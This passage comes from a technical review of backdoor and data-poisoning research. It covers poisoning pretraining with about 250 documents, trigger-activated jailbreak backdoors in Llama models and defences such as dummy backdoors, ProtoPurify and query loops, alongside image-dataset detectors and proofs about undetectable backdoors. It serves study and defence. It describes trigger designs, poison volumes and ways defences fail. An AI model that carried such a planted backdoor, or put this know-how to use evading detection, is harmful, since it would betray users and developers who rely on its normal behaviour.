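Triggers also vary more in language models. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) tests an inserted string, Shakespearean style and a particular sentence structure as triggers. PatchSearch can cut a sticker out of one photograph and paste it onto another, but a defender can't do that with a writing style.

Measuring the attack success rate takes more judgement for language models than for image classifiers, which either pick the target class or don't. For jailbreak backdoors, Souly and colleagues had another language model decide whether each reply complied with the request, while Iwahana and colleagues searched the replies for typical refusal phrases and counted every reply without one as a success. A rambling, useless answer could therefore count as a successful attack under the second method but not the first.

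### Captions are labels of a sort

Pan and colleagues left CLIP and similar models out of their scheme because the captions act as supervision, and the loss shows why this matters. If z is a picture's embedding and c is its caption's embedding, the picture's half of the loss is

−log [ exp(sim(z, c)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(z, cₖ)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over all the captions in the batch. This is the SimCLR loss with a caption in place of the second copy of the picture.

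In SimCLR, an attacker can only add something to a picture, so the link between trigger and target class has to form indirectly. When the training data includes captions, the attacker can put a sticker on a picture of a stop sign and caption it "a speed-limit sign". Training then pulls the embeddings of the picture and caption together, so the caption acts much like a wrong label in supervised learning.

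Image-text models train on captions, which don't sort pictures into classes. "A 50 sign outside a school" and "speed limit near Berlin" both describe speed-limit signs, but a detector that groups examples by label would put them in separate groups. The defender would first have to group the captions by meaning, which requires a trusted text encoder. However, the defender can check whether each caption matches its picture, which isn't possible with unlabelled photographs. An attacker could avoid that check by adding triggers only to pictures with accurate captions.

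CLIP can classify a picture without any fine-tuning, by comparing the picture's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a stop sign". There is then no fine-tuning set to treat as clean. A defender can still examine the encoder, though the detection method DECREE has had mixed results on CLIP.

### 250 documents

Earlier work on poisoned pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text. Souly and colleagues instead fixed the number of poisoned documents and varied the size of the model and of its training set. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using compute efficiently. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount. They repeated each setup with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using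 three random seeds for each number, which produced 72 models.

The backdoor makes the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document begins with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

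With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, yet the attack needed no more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may make up for the extra clean text.

A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table compares these 250 documents with the number an attacker would need for a 0.05% share, the lowest poison ratio that Pan and colleagues tested. All shares are of tokens, not documents.

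| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.05% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 3,600 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 11,900 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 41,700 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 77,400 |

These tests suggest that an attacker needs the same number of poisoned documents for a larger model, and has more web text to hide them in. If the attacker needed a fixed share of the training data instead, the largest model would take about 20 times as many documents as the smallest.

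The pattern also held for other backdoors. Souly and colleagues taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

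These results don't show that 250 web pages can backdoor a finished assistant. Souly and colleagues tested the gibberish backdoor without realistic post-training, and they say earlier findings are inconclusive about whether backdoors survive it. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the poison had been mixed into the data. Producing gibberish and switching language are also simple behaviours, and more elaborate ones may need more poisoned examples. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, so applying the constant number to larger models is an extrapolation.

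### Looking for one document in a million

The developer in this setting holds all the text, and holding all the data was a great advantage in the image settings. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the 13-billion-parameter model's training set contains 260 million documents, and about one in a million of them is poisoned.

A filter with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would flag 260,000 clean documents. The developer could delete them with little loss, since they make up only a thousandth of the text. But if it wanted to find the attacker, at most one flagged document in a thousand would be worth investigating.

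Finding the poison at all is the harder problem. The spectral signatures method looks for the direction in which embeddings vary most. If a share p of the examples lies at distance d from the rest along some direction, it contributes p(1 − p)d² to the variance there. In the earlier road-sign example, the poison was a fifth of the class and lay at distance 10, so it contributed 0.2 × 0.8 × 100 = 16. For one document in a million to contribute as much, it would have to lie at a distance of about 4,000. At a smaller distance, the method will pick up ordinary differences instead, such as those between recipes and legal contracts.

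ASSET looks for outliers in small batches. With 100 documents per batch, only about one batch in 10,000 would contain any poison, so this collection would be almost the same as a clean one for ASSET, which raised many false alarms on clean data.

Telltale needs a loss curve over many epochs. In the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, the model saw each example once, so the curve would have a single point.

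A low poison ratio makes it easier for the developer to assemble a clean reference set. If the developer picked 10,000 documents at random, the chance that none contained this attacker's poison would be about 99%.

The developer may not have to find every poisoned document. If a filter removed 150 of the 250, the remaining 100 would be too few, at least for this backdoor. The attacker could then plant 2,500, and the filter would have to catch 96% of them to leave only 100. The poison would still be only 0.0016% of the tokens. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of one widely used pretraining collection, so a few thousand documents may not be hard to plant.

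Gibberish is probably also among the easier kinds of poison to filter, because long runs of random tokens look unlike normal writing. A document that teaches a backdoor in fluent English would be harder to spot. Souly and colleagues also mention a 2025 attack that teaches a model a response to a secret prompt without either the prompt or the response appearing in the training data. A developer might miss this attack even after reading all the training data.

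### Three defences, three levels of access

Defences for language models therefore often start from a model that may already contain a backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues plant a second backdoor and then remove it. *Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a repair service called ProtoPurify. Hasan and Hossain only query the model.

| | Dummy backdoor | ProtoPurify | Output-to-input loops |
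|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | The model's trainer or its recipient | A service that repairs submitted models | Somebody who has downloaded a model |
| Access | Weights, and enough computing power to fine-tune them | Weights of the submitted model and of its clean base | Text queries |
| What the defender must know | What the attacker wants the model to do | Which base model it came from | What malicious output looks like |
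| Outcome | A repaired model | A repaired model | A warning |
| Largest model tested | 32 billion parameters | 8 billion | 15 billion |

### Planting a second backdoor and removing it

Iwahana and colleagues started from the idea that different triggers with the same purpose might work in similar ways inside the model. Whatever the trigger is, a jailbreak backdoor has to switch the model from refusing to complying. They measured the average change a trigger makes to a layer's activations,

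average of [h(T(x)) − h(x)]

where h(x) is the layer's activation for prompt x and T(x) is the same prompt with the trigger. Two triggers of the same kind changed the middle and later layers in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. For different kinds of trigger, it was usually between 0.6 and 0.8.

Similar replies might produce similar activations even without a shared mechanism. To check, Iwahana and colleagues tested a jailbreak that doesn't involve a backdoor, using 16 prompts where it produced much the same replies as the backdoors. The jailbreak's activation changes resembled those of the two backdoors less than the backdoors' changes resembled each other. This supports the idea of a shared mechanism between the backdoors, though 16 prompts is a small sample.

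The defence works as follows:

1. Choose a dummy trigger.
2. Fine-tune the model to comply with harmful requests that contain the dummy trigger, while still refusing those that don't.
3. Fine-tune it again to refuse the requests with the dummy trigger.

If the unknown backdoor uses the same internal switch, the third step should disable it too. A trainer can mix the dummy examples into the ordinary fine-tuning data, and someone who receives a finished model can add them afterwards.

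The main tests used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three kinds of unknown trigger. The attacker poisoned 200 examples, about 1% of the fine-tuning set. When the defender received an already backdoored model, the defence cut attack success from 55–93% to at most 7.1%. When the defender controlled the training, attack success fell to 3% or less. Fine-tuning the Llama model on refusals alone, without a dummy trigger, left attack success at 24–88%, so the second backdoor contributes to the defence.

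Iwahana and colleagues report no substantial loss of usefulness, but the received Mistral models' scores fell from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2 on a ten-point scale. The Llama models' scores rose slightly.

One result raises a question about how attack success was measured. A Llama model with a random string as its hidden trigger failed to refuse 86% of harmful prompts rewritten in the style of the Bible, before it was trained to react to that style. The backdoor may have spread to unusual text in general, or the rewriting may have garbled the requests so badly that the model no longer classified them as harmful. In the second case, the refusal-phrase test would still count its replies as successful attacks. Running the same prompts on a clean model would help distinguish these explanations.

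The main limitation is that the defender has to guess what the attacker wants. Iwahana and colleagues tried a dummy backdoor that makes the model begin its replies with an insult, and removing it hardly affected a jailbreak backdoor. They suggest planting several dummies with different purposes, which would take more computing power and might make the model less useful. They didn't test an attacker who knows about the defence and designs a backdoor that changes the activations differently.

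### Subtracting a typical backdoor

ProtoPurify doesn't require the service to know the trigger, the attacker's goal or the model's task. It relies on the observation that different backdoors tend to change a model's weights in related ways. The service first builds a collection of known backdoors:

1. Fine-tune the base model on a public dataset, once with a backdoor and once without.
2. Subtract the clean model's weights from the backdoored model's. Both have learned the task, so most of what remains should come from the backdoor.
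3. Repeat this with other attacks and datasets, then average the differences for each dataset into a "prototype".

When a customer submits a model, the service subtracts the base model's weights from the submitted ones and picks the prototype that best matches the difference. It leaves the lower layers alone, because changing them tends to damage the model's general use of language. In the upper layers, it splits each weight matrix's change into simple components:

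W′ − W_base = Σᵢ λᵢ aᵢbᵢᵀ

Here λᵢ is the strength of component i. If a component lines up unusually well with the prototype, the service multiplies its strength by 1 − α, with α between about 0.9 and 1. Suppose a change has components of strength 5, 3 and 2, and only the second lines up this well. With α = 0.9, the strengths become 5, 0.3 and 2. The repair takes five to ten minutes per model, and the service can reuse its prototypes for every model with the same architecture.

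The second step of the preparation, subtracting the clean model, was essential. When Chen and colleagues skipped it, 46% to 74% of attacks still succeeded on one dataset, and the repaired model was nearly useless on another.

The ProtoPurify paper reports tests on two models, five classification datasets and four attacks. Attack success stayed above 10% in 24 of the 40 classification tests and reached 33.1% in the worst one, although the abstract claims that ProtoPurify reduces it to below 10%. Clean accuracy fell by around nine percentage points in several tests, whereas the abstract claims a loss of less than 3%. Still, nearly every attack had succeeded more than 70% of the time before the repair. In six tests on conversations, attack success fell to 9% or less, even though the prototypes came from classification tasks.

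An attacker who knows the defence can strengthen the backdoor's components in advance, but in one test, strengthening them by half cut the model's accuracy to 48.3%. Chen and colleagues report that their defence also works against milder versions of this attack.

ProtoPurify is better at repairing a model than at diagnosing it. When a backdoor was planted by editing the weights directly, the model's average match with the prototype was about four times as strong as a clean fine-tuned model's. With a backdoor planted through poisoned data, the average match was 0.54, compared with 0.49 for the clean model, which is well within the normal variation. The service therefore couldn't reliably tell a customer whether the model contained a backdoor.

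ProtoPurify also needs a clean base model. Hasan and Hossain note that the original weights of models from public repositories are often unavailable. And if the backdoor came from poisoned pretraining text, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the base model has it too. Subtracting one set of weights from the other then cancels out the backdoor, so ProtoPurify cannot find it.

### Feeding a model its own replies

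Hasan and Hossain assume a defender who can only send prompts to the model and read its replies. Their method starts with an ordinary prompt such as "Tell me a joke" and sends each reply back as the next prompt in a new conversation, up to ten times. If a reply matches an entry on a list of malicious outputs, the test stops and flags the model.

They fine-tuned six models of 3 to 15 billion parameters to respond to triggers from eleven categories, such as requests for login details. They then tried 20 starting prompts on each backdoored model and each clean original. The loops set off a backdoor in 23 of the 120 combinations of backdoored model and prompt, across five of the six models. Repeating the same prompt ten times set one off in only one combination.

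The method flagged five of six backdoored models, missing only Gemma-3. It also flagged one of six clean models, Llama-3.2, on which it raised two false alarms. A defender needs a verdict on the whole model, so these counts are more useful than the method's 92% precision across individual alarms (23 of 25 correct). Stopping after four steps would have avoided both false alarms and still flagged the same five backdoored models, but Hasan and Hossain chose that limit after seeing the results.

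Even the count of five may be too high. The only alarm for the backdoored Llama-3.2 came from the prompt "What is AI?" and was in the "surveillance" category. One of the false alarms for the clean Llama-3.2 came from its mention of surveillance cameras as a use of AI, so the alarm for the backdoored version could also have had a cause unrelated to the backdoor.

The larger problem is that 1,600 of the 2,000 fine-tuning examples contained a trigger. Hasan and Hossain explain that when a reply is sent back as a prompt, the model writes what a user might say next, and 80% of the users in its fine-tuning data gave a trigger. The loop works largely because the model writes its own trigger. They acknowledge that realistic attacks poison 1% to 3% of the data and that their method might do much worse at those rates. The share was even smaller in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues,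 and it's hard to see why a model would drift towards a phrase from 250 documents.

A customer who can see the probability of each token can use BAIT, which is better tested. According to Hasan and Hossain, it scored 0.98 on a collection of 153 models, where 1 means that every backdoored model ranks above every clean one. They also describe ICLScan, which needs only text replies. It puts a few examples of a new trigger into a prompt among many normal examples. A backdoored model tends to pick up the new trigger, while a clean model follows the normal examples. ICLScan's reported results are close to perfect with 10 to 20 queries, but the customer has to know what kind of behaviour the attacker wanted, which is also the main weakness of the dummy backdoor.

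## How much does detection depend on clean reference data, and can it ever be guaranteed?

A road authority that finds yellow stickers on a fifth of its speed-limit photographs can't tell from those photographs alone whether somebody tampered with them or one town puts stickers on its signs. If it also has photographs it knows to be clean, it can compare the two sets. Many defences therefore start from a clean reference set, but they differ in how many images they need and whether those images need labels.

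| Method | Trusted images | Labels needed? | How a defender could get them | Other main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion training | At least 2,000, according to Pan and colleagues | Yes | Take and label its own photographs | Random labels break the link between genuine features and classes, but not the trigger's link to the target class |
| ASSET | 1,000 | No | Manual inspection or automatic screening | At most half of the dataset is poisoned |
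| Prototype-guided learning | About 10 per class | Yes | Check a few images of each class by hand | Poisoned images either lie far from clean ones or look mislabelled to the model |
| Telltale | None | – | – | The losses of poisoned images fluctuate differently |
| PatchSearch | None | – | – | The trigger is a small patch |
| Trusted Core | None | – | The method selects its own from the suspect data | Clean images form the largest cluster in every class |

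Prototype-guided learning needs ten trusted images per class, which is 100 for CIFAR-10, 430 for German traffic signs and 10,000 for ImageNet-1K. It needs less trusted data than ASSET only when there are fewer than about 100 classes.

### How common is a clean reference set?

According to Abad and colleagues, many defences require clean training data as well as the usual clean holdout set. They consider this unrealistic when developers distribute models to large communities, as on Hugging Face, and recommend designing defences that use other images with the same kind of features. The problem affects much of the field, because nearly 60% of the defences in their review work on already trained models.

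Methods that search a training set also often assume that clean data is available. Of the seven earlier detectors that Gao and colleagues compare with Telltale, five need reserved clean data: SPECTRE, SCAn, Beatrix, confusion training and ASSET.

The assumption that a holdout set is clean may look harmless partly because researchers use the set both to measure clean accuracy and to define what is normal for a detector. If 10 of 1,000 test images are poisoned, the measured accuracy changes by at most one percentage point, but the same ten images can ruin the detector.

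### How many images are enough?

ASSET needs far fewer than 1,000 reference images, at least against simple triggers. Pan and colleagues varied the number of reference images on CIFAR-10, with BadNets patches on 5% of the whole training set. With 5,000 reference images, ASSET found 99.5% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 0.2% of the clean ones. With only ten, one from each class, it still found 98.2% and wrongly flagged 1.0%. Against the Blended trigger, the detection rate never fell below 99.9%.

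Guo and colleagues ran a similar test of prototype-guided learning, using a visible pattern on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set. When they cut the clean images from ten per class to one, the detection rate stayed at 99% and the attack success rate at 1%, but the false alarm rate rose from 2% to 7%. Clean accuracy fell from 92% to 87% because the method makes the model unlearn the images it wrongly flags.

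These results are encouraging for an authority that can check ten photographs much more carefully than 1,000. But both tests used triggers that many detectors find easily, and neither shows how few images would be enough against an attack like Narcissus.

A clean reference set isn't enough if the method uses it badly. Guo and colleagues also tested ASD, an older defence that gets the same ten clean images per class. They used the attack with cover samples (correctly labelled images with the trigger), again with 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. ASD put 39% of the poisoned images and 51% of the clean ones in its suspicious group, which is worse than sorting the images at random. Prototype-guided learning flagged 96% of the poisoned images and 3% of the clean ones.

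### Clean but different images

The reference images also have to resemble the clean part of the suspect data. Pan and colleagues tested this by searching for BadNets images in CIFAR-10 with reference sets from other benchmarks:

| Source of the reference images | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 0.55% |
| CIFAR-100, other small images of objects and animals | 98.6% | 0.81% |
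| STL-10, similar classes from another source | 87.3% | 3.21% |
| GTSRB, German traffic signs | 0% | 100% |

The STL-10 result is worse than it looks, since it leaves about 318 of the 2,500 poisoned images in the dataset. Taken literally, the traffic-sign result means that ASSET flagged every clean image and no poisoned one, so reversing its answers would give a perfect detector. That is hard to reconcile with ASSET's cut-off, which is fitted to the least suspicious half of the data, and that half must be mostly clean. The safest conclusion is that the method failed completely in this test.

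A road authority may have to choose between reference images that match the suspect photographs and reference images it can trust. A random sample of the suspect photographs matches the rest but may contain poison. Photographs that the authority's own staff take are easier to trust, but they may come from a different camera, season or region.

### Poison in the reference set

ASSET trains its detector to give a low loss to every image in the reference set. If one of those images contains the trigger, the detector learns to treat the trigger as normal. Pan and colleagues measured the effect by adding BadNets images to a reference set of 1,000. One such image reduced the share of poisoned images that ASSET detected from 99.5% to 85.4%. Five reduced it to 78.7%, and ten reduced it to below 10%.

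The first of these drops may already be enough to defeat the defence. A detection rate of 85.4% misses 365 of the 2,500 poisoned images. In the same paper, anti-backdoor learning also left 365 BadNets images in this dataset, and the attack still succeeded 88.6% of the time.

In their *META-SIFT* study, Zeng and colleagues found the same weakness across five representative defences. Performance deteriorated sharply when poisoned samples made up less than 1% of the clean set. They also found that neither people nor automatic tools picked out clean data precisely enough to support the defences.

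Choosing the reference set at random isn't safe either. If 2% of the authority's photographs are poisoned, a random 1,000 will contain about 20 poisoned images. Even with Narcissus, which poisons only 25 of 50,000 images, a random set of 1,000 would have just a 60% chance of being clean. A very small set is more likely to be clean, since ten random photographs from the authority's collection would contain no poisoned images 82% of the time, but a single poisoned photograph would make up a tenth of the set.

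META-SIFT, which selects the clean set automatically, did very well in its original tests, but later results were mixed. When Abad and colleagues tested it as a complete defence on ImageNet-1K, it was the only method that worked, with clean accuracy of roughly 66% to 80% and an attack success rate of at most 1%. On CIFAR-100, average accuracy was only 12.6% even without poison. With 20% of the training set poisoned, accuracy was 9.1% and the attack still succeeded 68.3% of the time. They ran every defence with its default settings. Better tuning might have helped, but a defender who doesn't know the attack has little basis for choosing other settings.

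### Le Cam's bound

These failures might come from imperfect methods, or the problem might have no perfect solution. Pan and colleagues use Le Cam's bound, a classic result in statistics, to argue that a perfect detector does exist.

Suppose a detector sees one image and has to decide whether it came from the clean distribution P or the poisoned distribution Q. Let A be the set of all images that the detector flags. Its false alarm rate is P(A), the probability that a clean image is in A, and the share of poisoned images it misses is 1 − Q(A). The average of the two errors is

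½ [P(A) + 1 − Q(A)] = ½ [1 − (Q(A) − P(A))]

The best detector therefore makes Q(A) − P(A) as large as possible. The largest value this difference can take is called the total variation distance, or TV, so

lowest average error = (1 − TV) / 2

If the two distributions are identical, their total variation distance (TV) is 0 and the best detector is wrong half the time. If TV is 0.9, the lowest average error is 5%. If no image could come from both distributions, TV is 1 and the lowest average error is 0.

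For example, suppose that 10% of genuine speed-limit photographs show snow on the sign. A dishonest supplier adds more photographs of real speed-limit signs in snow, so that the model learns to associate snow with speed limits. The extra photographs look just like the snowy ones that the authority already had, so the best a detector can do is flag every photograph with snow. It catches all the extra photographs and wrongly flags 10% of the others, so TV is 0.9 and the average error is 5%.

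The 5% is an average of two rates, not the share of images the detector gets wrong. Suppose the authority has 800 genuine speed-limit photographs and the supplier adds 200. The detector flags all 200 along with 80 of the genuine ones, so it misjudges 8% of the thousand photographs.

### Does a perfect detector exist?

Pan and colleagues reason that every kind of poisoning moves images away from the clean distribution. They conclude that the clean and poisoned distributions have disjoint support, which roughly means that no image could come from both. The total variation distance between them is then 1, so a detector that makes no errors must exist. They add the condition that poisoned samples don't occur naturally in the clean distribution, and present ASSET as an attempt to find this detector using a clean reference set.

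The argument depends entirely on that condition, because two distributions can differ and still overlap. The condition is plausible for a BadNets patch, since a square of a specific colour in a specific corner almost never appears by chance, so TV would be close to 1, though perhaps not exactly 1. The condition is false for a natural trigger such as glasses or snow.

Even when a perfect detector exists, the defender may not be able to find it. The best detector compares how likely an image is under P with how likely it is under Q, and the defender knows neither distribution. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values with 256 possible levels each, so there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images. The defender can't estimate a distribution over that many images from a thousand reference images without also assuming something about which images are similar.

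Finite samples can also make two identical distributions look disjoint. The authority's 1,000 reference photographs and 10,000 suspect ones probably have no image in common, even if all of them are clean. A detector that memorised the reference set and flagged everything else would separate the two sets perfectly but be useless. ASSET's inner loop is partly meant to prevent such memorisation.

How many examples a method needs to find a good detector is its sample complexity, and Pan and colleagues say that ASSET's is still unknown. The success with ten reference images suggests that some triggers need very few. Their test with an informed attacker points the other way. When the attacker knew every detail of the defence and adjusted the Narcissus images to evade it, ASSET found only 36.0% of them and wrongly flagged 17.6% of the clean images. The existence argument applies just as well to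 those adjusted images, but it didn't help ASSET find them. (The adjustment also weakened the attack, which succeeded only 25.3% of the time without a defence.)

Perfectly separating P from Q would also not show that an image is malicious. Photographs from a new camera may hardly overlap with the reference photographs, and a detector could then separate them as easily as poisoned ones. The traffic-sign test was an extreme case, because every clean CIFAR-10 image was unlike anything in the reference set.

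### A backdoor or a natural feature?

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without assumptions about the data, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature. Tampering and local custom, for example, can produce the same dataset of the stickered speed-limit signs. A detector that uses only the dataset must return the same result in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

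This doesn't contradict Le Cam's bound, which takes the clean distribution as given. Khaddaj and colleagues consider a defender who doesn't know what clean data looks like. A clean reference set can provide that information. If none of the authority's trusted photographs has a sticker, the natural explanation becomes less likely.

Khaddaj and colleagues add a different assumption, that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. Roughly, a feature is strong if adding a few training examples that have it greatly changes the model's predictions on other examples that have it. To estimate this, the defender trains many models on different random subsets of the data and measures how each training example affects the predictions. The defender then looks for a group of examples that strongly support one another. The method has a theoretical guarantee if the backdoor is the strongest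 feature and the estimates are accurate enough.

That guarantee needs no clean reference set, but it assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. An attacker can try to break this assumption with cover samples, which make the trigger less decisive, so a natural feature could end up stronger. A clean dataset also has a strongest feature, and removing the examples that contain it might damage the classifier for no benefit.

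The snow example shows that a defender can sometimes repair a dataset without identifying the poison. If 10% of the trusted speed-limit photographs show snow but 28% of the suspect ones do, the authority can see that there are too many snowy photographs. It can't tell which 80 of the 280 are genuine, but deleting 200 of them at random would restore the original mix, because the supplier's photographs are no different from the others. This wouldn't work for stop signs with stickers and wrong labels, because the model would still learn the wrong rule from each poisoned image that remained.

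### When the attacker trained the model

Other theoretical results concern a finished model instead of a dataset. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a customer who pays somebody else to train a classifier. They prove two results, which differ in what the customer can see:

| | The customer can only send queries | The customer sees the whole model and its training data |
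|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two simple kinds: models built on random Fourier features, and networks with one hidden layer of random units |
| Unproven assumption | Secure digital signatures exist | Certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice |
| What no efficient test can do | Find an input on which the backdoored and original models differ | Distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one noticeably better than by guessing |

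"Efficient" here means that the running time doesn't grow explosively with the size of the problem. This condition matters because the backdoored and original models differ on some inputs, and a customer with unlimited time could find one by trying every possible input. Le Cam's bound doesn't account for computing time, so a perfect detector can exist even if it would take too long for anyone to run.

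The proofs rule out a scanner that would efficiently detect every possible backdoor in every finished model. They require an attacker who controls the training, so they don't apply to somebody who only adds pictures to a dataset. The result for customers who can see the whole model doesn't cover ordinary deep networks such as a ResNet-18. The proofs also don't imply that existing backdoors are undetectable. DECREE found most of the backdoored encoders in its own tests, where the attackers had not used cryptography to hide anything.

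Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) extend the result to neural networks more generally in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. Their backdoor stays hidden even from a customer who can read the weights, but only if the seller has obfuscated the model, or rewritten it to make its inner workings unintelligible. A customer could refuse to accept an obfuscated model.

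*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (2024), by Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, includes a more hopeful result. In the paper's setting, the attacker changes a function's output on a randomly chosen trigger and leaves it the same almost everywhere else, and the defender has to recognise the trigger when it arrives as an input. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can efficiently learn from examples. For general circuits of moderate size, no efficient defence exists if a strong form of obfuscation is possible. The hopeful result also assumes that the trigger is chosen at random, and real attackers don't have to choose it that way.

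Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that in some cases a defender can remove a backdoor it can't detect. Their methods only query the suspect model and combine its answers to recover the correct one. They require the true relationship between inputs and labels to be mathematically simple, for instance close to a linear function or a polynomial. It isn't clear that the relationship between a photograph's pixels and the sign it shows is that simple.

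### What tests can show without a guarantee

No proof covers the image classifiers people use in practice, so confidence in a defence has to come from tests. Abad and colleagues found that these tests are often narrow. Over 73% of the defences in their review were tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence, so the rest offer no evidence about the attacker who matters most to a claim of reliability.

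A defence may also succeed partly by luck. Abad and colleagues tested each defence ten times on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, with BadNets patches on 0.5% of the training set. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of them. A defender who runs one of these variable defences once may get a safe model or a backdoored one, and would need trusted data and knowledge of the trigger to tell which.
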